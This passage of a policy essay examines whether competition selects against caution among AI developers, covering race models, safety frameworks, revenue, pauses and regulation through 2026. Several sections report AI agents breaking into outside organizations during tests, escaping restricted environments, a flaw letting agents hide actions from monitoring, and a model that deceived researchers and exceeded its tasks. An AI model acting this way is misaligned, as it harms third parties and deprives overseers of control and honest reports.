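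In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also find it harder to hold back when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds. Openness therefore makes restraint easier to sustain when rivals can observe and respond to each other. By contrast, ignorance is an advantage in the 2013 model, where teams choose once and can't react.

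### Can a careful leader raise the standard?

Some developers and their supporters think that a careful leading company can prompt its competitors to be more careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top". The careful company shows that it can take a precaution and still compete, customers and employees come to expect the precaution, and competitors adopt it too. Regulators can then require what the leading companies already do. Critch himself cites work by Will Hunt on races to the top in other industries, and accepts that competition may take different forms in different markets.

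Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues offer some theoretical support. As UChicago Harris summarizes their result, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. One lab's restraint improves its rivals' odds of winning, which gives them less reason to hurry if the prize makes up most of what they hope to gain, but can make speed more attractive if the prize is small. With three labs, a small act of restraint slows the others only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and with four labs the threshold rises to eight times. Even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

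The model by Armstrong and colleagues can also show how a team committed to safety would affect a race. If two teams have full enmity, μ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose one of them is replaced by a team that takes every precaution whatever happens. If the other team keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44%. But if the other team knows about the commitment, its best response is to raise its safety level to about 0.82. The other team still wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

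In this example, competition selects against the careful team, but the race still becomes much safer because the rival no longer has to take such large risks to win. If the careful team joins two ordinary teams instead of replacing one of them, it wins about 4% of races and the chance of disaster stays at about 50%, because the two ordinary teams are still competing with each other.

A careful company must therefore either replace a less careful one or influence several rivals at once, which usually requires being near the front. Grace's runner on the ice could give the same justification, so the company's example must do more good than its speed does harm. Its rivals must also believe that it will stay careful. The ordinary team in the two-team race has no reason to raise its safety above 0.5 if it expects the other team to drop its precautions under pressure.

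## Imitation, growth and exit among AI developers since 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed the precautions it would take if its models became capable of certain serious harms. For instance, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before its release. Anthropic hoped that its competitors would adopt similar policies, and their responses are some of the best evidence on whether developers imitate each other's caution.

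### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI published a similar framework three months later. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, followed in May 2024, the third frontier developer to do so, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic (2026) cites both as evidence that its example worked. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic.

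Other developers' safety policies had influences besides Anthropic's example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such policies earlier in 2023. In May 2024 sixteen companies publicly promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having detailed policies before then. Four more companies made the promise later. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty had published a policy. Nine of those twelve policies therefore came after the Seoul promise, which makes them weaker evidence of imitation than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. The other eight companies seem to have suffered little for being late.

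Companies were least likely to adopt the parts of a framework that could keep a product off the market. All twelve companies describe precautions for releasing models and some form of oversight, but METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, has neither. This is a milder version of the gap between official commitments and practice that Meyer and his colleagues expected in new states.

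### Rules that loosen when rivals are careless

Developers can also copy each other's laxity, and some have planned for it. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that soon drew criticism (Fortune 2025). OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. If OpenAI keeps to these conditions, it won't lower its safeguards all the way to the level of one careless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

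Google DeepMind had warned two months earlier that it might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, since one company's defences against theft do much less good if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. By September 2025 the company had removed the warning from the relevant passage of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and it did not restore the warning there in April 2026. It still argues that such measures protect society only if all relevant developers take them.

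Meta's rules could loosen without any announcement. Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack with catastrophic results and Meta could not reduce the risk. It also considered only harms that nobody could already cause with existing tools and resources. Once a competitor has released a model that helps attackers just as much, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables the attack, so the promise to stop no longer applies.

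Meta has since tightened this test but softened the response. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, Meta mainly assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack. It now compares its models with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so a rival's careless release should no longer excuse one by Meta. But the instruction for the highest level of risk has changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also promises "preparedness" reports and a "model spec". OpenAI was already using both terms, which suggests that Meta copied some of its new precautions.

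Meta and Google DeepMind published their first versions of these conditions within a day of each other in February 2025, so neither could have copied the other's finished text. They were probably responding to the same pressures, including that month's deadline for the Seoul promises.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the choice behind all these clauses. A developer can judge its models against a fixed standard or by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. A fixed standard could handicap a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions. Using marginal risk avoids this but allows total risk to rise gradually. If ten developers release models one after another, and each raises the existing risk by the 10% its rule allows, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high.

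### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's original promise was stricter. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did.

Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic explains that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.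 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is almost exactly the argument that competition selects against caution, made by a company that such selection would harm. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", and reports in its announcement that it put its third level of precautions into effect alone and at reasonable cost. So it relaxed its rules because of a loss it expected, not one it had suffered. Its decision is good evidence that competition can change a company's conduct, but not that cautious companies had been losing out in the market.

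Some of Anthropic's reasons have little to do with competitors. Anthropic had found it unexpectedly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also acted slowly. A company acting alone may be unable to achieve the strictest security, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organization, that calls this level of security "currently not possible".

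Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses that lead. If all its frontier competitors can make such a case, it will at least match their precautions, and will delay if necessary. If one competitor introduces a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but might not delay.

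The first promise matches a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' race of starting safely and then copying the opponent. None of the three promises requires Anthropic to pause when it is level with a careless competitor, the situation in which the old promise would have put it at the greatest disadvantage. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

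People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open admission to a quiet breach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on that post found it odd to treat an earlier promise to delay as lapsing whenever other groups carried on. Both sides have a point, since Anthropic could always change the policy, but the policy required a pause until it did.

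### Copying a competitor's precaution

Anthropic soon tried again to lead by example. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

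Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took a different view three days later. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a company can delay a model on its own and stay competitive, at least for a while. Anthropic had changed its policy because it doubted that a careful company could always do so.

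OpenAI responded within days, compared with three months for its first safety framework. But it might have promised more outside scrutiny even without Anthropic's example, because it needed to reassure customers and legislators after an incident in July. During a test of their hacking ability, a large group of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

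Promising to admit evaluators is also much easier than acting on what they find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier that year and found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Still, the review shows that outsiders with access can find important problems. It began before Altman's promise, so he was partly extending something OpenAI had already tried.

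### Who leads and who grows

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that holds back its best model for a month may lose more than half the time it could have expected to lead. But it also soon gets another chance to lead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever is first wins nearly everything. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is also weaker as a result, because Anthropic will seldom have such a lead for long.

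Revenue is a better measure of lasting success. Developers usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in mid-August.

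| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Summer of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $9 billion | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $6 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the two | 14% | 31% | about 60% |

For 2025 the selection rate s is ln 9 − ln(20/6), or about 1.0, in favour of the firm better known for caution. At that rate one kind of firm could take over most of a market within five years. The less certain figures for 2026 give an s of around 2. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, which would lower the 2026 estimate somewhat.

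These figures don't show that caution caused Anthropic's growth. Anthropic started at a sixth of OpenAI's size, and a small company can multiply its sales more easily than a large one. It also concentrated on business customers and tools for programmers, which sold extremely well in 2025, while OpenAI depended more on consumer subscriptions. Anthropic might have grown even faster with fewer precautions. Because we are comparing only two companies, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

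The comparison does count against a strong version of the selection argument. Whatever burden Anthropic's precautions imposed up to 2025, they did not stop it from outgrowing its main competitor. Some may have helped, since a bank or a hospital has good reason to avoid a supplier whose systems leak data or ignore instructions. Buyers can see this kind of safety, so any advantage it brings is weak evidence of how the market treats precautions against rare harm to outsiders.

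Reputation is also a poor measure of caution, so independent ratings are useful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. In December Anthropic kept its C+, while OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. The lowest-rated companies did not pull ahead that year. Google and Meta don't publish comparable revenue figures for their models, but Meta clearly lost ground when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers.

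Price's equation can separate the effect of growth from that of changes in conduct. The grades are based on numerical scores, on which a C is about 2. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.67 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.31. If we weight each score by the company's run rate at the start and end of 2025, the average rises from 2.18 to 2.42. If the scores had not changed, it would have risen to 2.27. Selection therefore accounts for 0.09 of the increase. Changes within the companies, nearly all at OpenAI, account for the other 0.15. Both parts are positive, which is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts.

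This calculation is rough because the scores cover half a year and the revenue covers a whole one. The index rewards published policies as well as conduct, and such ratings can differ widely. METR found all nine elements it looked for in Meta's 2025 framework, as in Anthropic's, but the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D. METR checked whether each element was present, not how good it was. Anthropic's relaxation of its policy in 2026 would also count as change within a company, and would carry more weight than in 2023 because Anthropic is now much larger.

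### Developers that left the frontier

Several developers have left the frontier or lost their independence since 2023.

| Developer | What happened | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection AI | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 | Too little revenue to pay for ever larger models |
| Adept | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in June 2024 | The burden of raising more money |
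| Character.AI | Google hired its founders in August 2024, and it gave up training its own largest models | The cost of training |
| Aleph Alpha | It turned in 2024 to helping organizations use AI | Competition from much richer developers |
| 01.AI | It stopped pursuing the largest models by early 2025 | The cost of training |
| xAI | SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it stayed at the frontier | Musk controlled both companies, and xAI needed capital |

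None of these companies publicly blamed the cost of safety. They might not have said so if it had played a part, but the shortage of money is a sufficient explanation, since training a leading model cost far more than most start-ups could afford. Character.AI was accused of doing too little about safety. Parents began suing the company in October 2024 over harm they said its chatbots had done to teenagers, but its founders had already left for Google.

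Exits unrelated to caution add nothing to s, but they can still affect safety by changing the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually make a race safer. In these exits, however, the researchers mostly moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could give them far more computing power than they had before.

The entry of new developers also matters. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and promised that the company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion within a year. Friedman allowed that a firm can survive without profits if outsiders keep supplying resources, as investors have done here so far. But the company's promise won't be tested until it has a finished model to withhold.

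### The pauses of 2026

Delays are a more direct test, because a developer that waits gives its competitors time to gain on it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped having outsiders test its models' hacking ability.

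OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

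During the second pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

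OpenAI acted like a safety-conscious developer in both cases, but its motives were mixed. Releasing an assistant that ignored instructions could also have hurt its business, because customers would soon have noticed. The pauses followed real intrusions that exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations, so they were more a response to a problem that had already occurred than a precaution against a danger nobody had yet seen.

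In Gan's model, three racing labs would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 8.3%, or roughly 3% for an 11-day delay. Either OpenAI thought the pause lowered the hazard by more than that, or it was under less pressure than the model assumes. A security failure also endangers the company itself, a risk that Gan's threshold doesn't count separately.

The delays may have hurt OpenAI's standing. In early September its GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and shared first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic released that model two days after OpenAI's second pause began, so the pause can't explain the model's success. But without GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had one fewer way to respond in October.

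The delays had no obvious immediate effect on investors. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. The report that put its recurring revenue near $70 billion came out the same day. Neither figure reliably measures the effect of the delays, because revenue reflects earlier sales and the valuation was one OpenAI sought, not one investors had agreed to.

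By late October it was harder to separate the damage done by the accidents from the damage done by the delays. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A customer who leaves after receiving such a notice is punishing OpenAI for the intrusion, not for the pause that followed. A company that had paused before any accident would be a much better test of the effects of pausing, but its competitors might then see no reason to slow down. In August, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their training, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had held back alone.

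### Contests inside companies

Rendall's observation that politics within states often moves faster than competition between them fits OpenAI well. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

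OpenAI's founders had given the board its power so that the company's mission would come before profit, but the board could not use that power against the combined opposition of staff and investors. Many employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. The board did not accuse Altman of carelessness about safety, so its defeat was not simply a defeat for the cautious side.

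The next conflict was more clearly about caution. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, and so did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, that August.

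When people who would have argued for delay move from OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, both companies can change without changing how much caution there is in the industry. If careful researchers keep gathering at one company, caution becomes a more lasting trait of that company, as the selection argument requires, and the company gains an advantage in hiring. A developer that relaxes its rules to keep up with competitors risks losing some of the people who make it competitive.

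Anthropic also lost a researcher this way in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Resignations like his attract attention, whereas an engineer who finds a company too slow can move to a competitor without publicly explaining why. Public departures therefore probably exaggerate how far staff push for caution.

Investors have pressed companies to change their legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a subsidiary in 2019 that could pay investors a limited return. By 2025 it needed far more capital, and in March the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank could cut its contribution if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but abandoned that part of the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of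 California and Delaware. In October the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

Competition put pressure on OpenAI's finances rather than drawing away customers who objected to its nonprofit parent. The company could not raise enough money to keep up without loosening the limits on what investors could earn. xAI went further and had given up its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024.

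Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, with a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the change log in its July policy. According to the same log, Anthropic also moved towards secrecy by dropping its promise to show complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises them only to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal cuts. OpenAI's board also had strong powers on paper in 2023, but lost when it used them against the wishes of staff and investors. Anthropic's trust has not yet had a public fight of that kind.

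## How governments and rivalry between states change the pressure on AI developers

Waltz noted that firms, unlike states, compete within limits that governments set. A legislature or court can therefore change which conduct is profitable in the AI market. Governments can protect careful developers from careless competitors, but they can also make caution more expensive than the market alone would.

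### How an authority can protect careful developers

Suppose a precaution reduces a developer's growth by 10 percentage points a year. Competitors that skip it then have a selection advantage of s = 0.1 and would take about 44 years to go from 10% of the market to 90%. A law that makes everyone take the precaution removes this advantage. If the law requires only half as much, and the loss of growth is proportional, the advantage halves and the time doubles to 88 years. A legal minimum therefore helps careful developers even if it is well below what they already do, but it gives nobody a reason to exceed it.

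Liability makes developers pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so its owners could bear $100 billion in damage. Lawsuits are therefore a greater threat to the largest developers than to a start-up with little to lose. But victims would have to prove who caused the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker used several companies' models.

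Both remedies require someone to check what developers do. Otherwise a company can claim to take a precaution, skip it and outgrow its honest competitors. Outside auditors can prevent this, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that they report more truthfully when the company they inspect doesn't choose and pay them.

Governments can also allow competitors to agree on precautions. An agreement among AI developers to delay their models might break antitrust law, because it restricts supply. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Courts have some reason to distrust such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust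 beyond what the law required. An exemption for AI developers would need supervision to ensure that they agreed on more caution. The US Defense Production Act offers a model, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for voluntary agreements that the government oversees.

### What the law required by December 2026

| Rule | Legally binding | Start | Use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
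| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Requests for information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | 1 January 2027 | Registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Start of 2027 | None |
| White House accord | No | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal means of enforcement |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A fine of 3% is about eleven days' revenue, which is enough to matter even to a large developer.

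So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had received one by 26 August. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their agents' break-ins, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The two rounds were 74 days apart, longer than the seven weeks that a lead in AI capability typically lasts.

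Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She called investigations a possible next step (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In late November, campaigners and researchers were still urging the EU to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By early December, the Commission had not publicly taken any of these steps against a frontier developer.

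The Act's reach is also uncertain. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply to testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the EU can act after a model escapes but has little power over the tests that make an escape possible. The Commission also has few safety staff. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on safety.

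New York's law, the RAISE Act, relies more on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. OpenAI takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes, based on its reported revenue in August 2026.

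The Act makes companies' promises legally binding, but each company writes its own. A developer with a strict framework could pay a penalty for conduct that would be legal under a competitor's vaguer one. It could reduce that risk by weakening its framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Every framework must address certain subjects, including outside evaluation and protection against theft, but the law sets stricter minimum requirements for disclosure than for conduct.

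Customers will learn less than regulators because, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's public-records law does not cover the incident reports. California already requires the same kinds of framework and transparency report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also requires independent safety audits, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. Audits could make developers more likely to follow their frameworks, if the auditors are independent in practice.

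The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as legally unenforceable. A company that ignores the accord therefore risks embarrassment, and perhaps a complaint that it misled the public.

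Congress could replace it with something stronger. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced on 24 September, that would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In November the Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, but the president could veto such a bill.

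### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also punish a developer for caution, as the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That September it insisted that Anthropic's model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". In its court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

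The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it has bought. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts.

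The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. She called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

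On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

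The dispute had not ended by late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing. Meanwhile the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling did not bar the rest of the government from using it.

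Anthropic acted as a safety-conscious developer in this instance, accepting lost sales to prevent what it considered serious harm. The government also had a serious argument, because a company that can restrict military operations holds a power that voters never gave it. But under the majority's reading, a supplier gets no credit for restricting its model for safety reasons, so other developers that want military contracts have reason to impose fewer restrictions.

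The direct loss was small. Even if all $200 million had fallen within one year, it would have been about 0.3% of Anthropic's reported revenue run rate in July 2026. The order to contractors could have cost much more, but Judge Lin had suspended the measures before her in March. A weak state that offends a powerful one has no comparable court.

### Money and the refusal to regulate

States also subsidize AI. In January 2025 Chinese state-backed investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. That July the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres. Public money can give a careful developer time that impatient investors would not, but it adds to the pressure to hurry if officials give it to whoever advances fastest. A government could attach safety conditions to its subsidies, as it can to its purchases.

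A government can leave existing market pressure on AI developers in place by refusing to regulate, or it can go further and try to stop others from regulating. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order described the country as in a race with its adversaries. He had also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. These measures make it riskier for New York or the EU to maintain minimum standards, even if their laws survive.

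### How anarchy could reach developers through their governments

Trump's order reflects a broader argument about why governments may fail to restrain AI developers. A government can make its own developers careful, but no one can force a rival government to do the same. If officials fear that restrictions would let the rival get ahead, they leave their developers free or even push them to go faster. Competition between states under anarchy thus leads governments to weaken the rules that were supposed to protect developers from competition with each other.

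American leaders often talk this way. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In late September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Chinese leaders put more emphasis on self-reliance. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI but also warned of unprecedented risks. That October, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies such as chips.

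Such statements show that leaders invoke rivalry, but not that rivalry determines what they do. A politician or company that dislikes regulation for other reasons can use China as an excuse. IT之家's *纽约推出 AI 监管新规，OpenAI、Anthropic 需 72 小时内上报安全事故* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, criticized technology companies for treating any damage as acceptable if they win the race.

The new laws are evidence against the two-layer argument, but weaker than they seem. The governments that passed them can restrain AI developers without being responsible for the military balance with China, because New York and Illinois do not handle national defence and EU members still control their own armies. The American federal government, which is responsible for that balance, has been the most reluctant to restrain developers.

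China is a better counterexample because it is a great power and regulates AI at home. Its rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents as a result. But rules about how chatbots interact with users may do little to slow the development of more powerful models.

During the Cold War, the United States licensed and inspected civilian nuclear reactors, but the plants that made plutonium for weapons, such as Hanford in Washington State, largely escaped outside regulation and left severe contamination. Rivalry apparently weakened safety rules most where the technology contributed directly to military power. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate with AI, because the same model can write a company's software and help an army attack a network.

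Rival governments can also talk to each other about AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. Neither side agreed to limit its developers. The 1963 hotline agreement did not limit American or Soviet weapons either, but the two countries signed a partial ban on nuclear tests two months later.

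### When a state would restrain its developers

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study races in which states can gain an advantage by cutting corners on safety, though an accident may also harm everyone else. A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a state mainly fears falling behind or mainly wants to get ahead.

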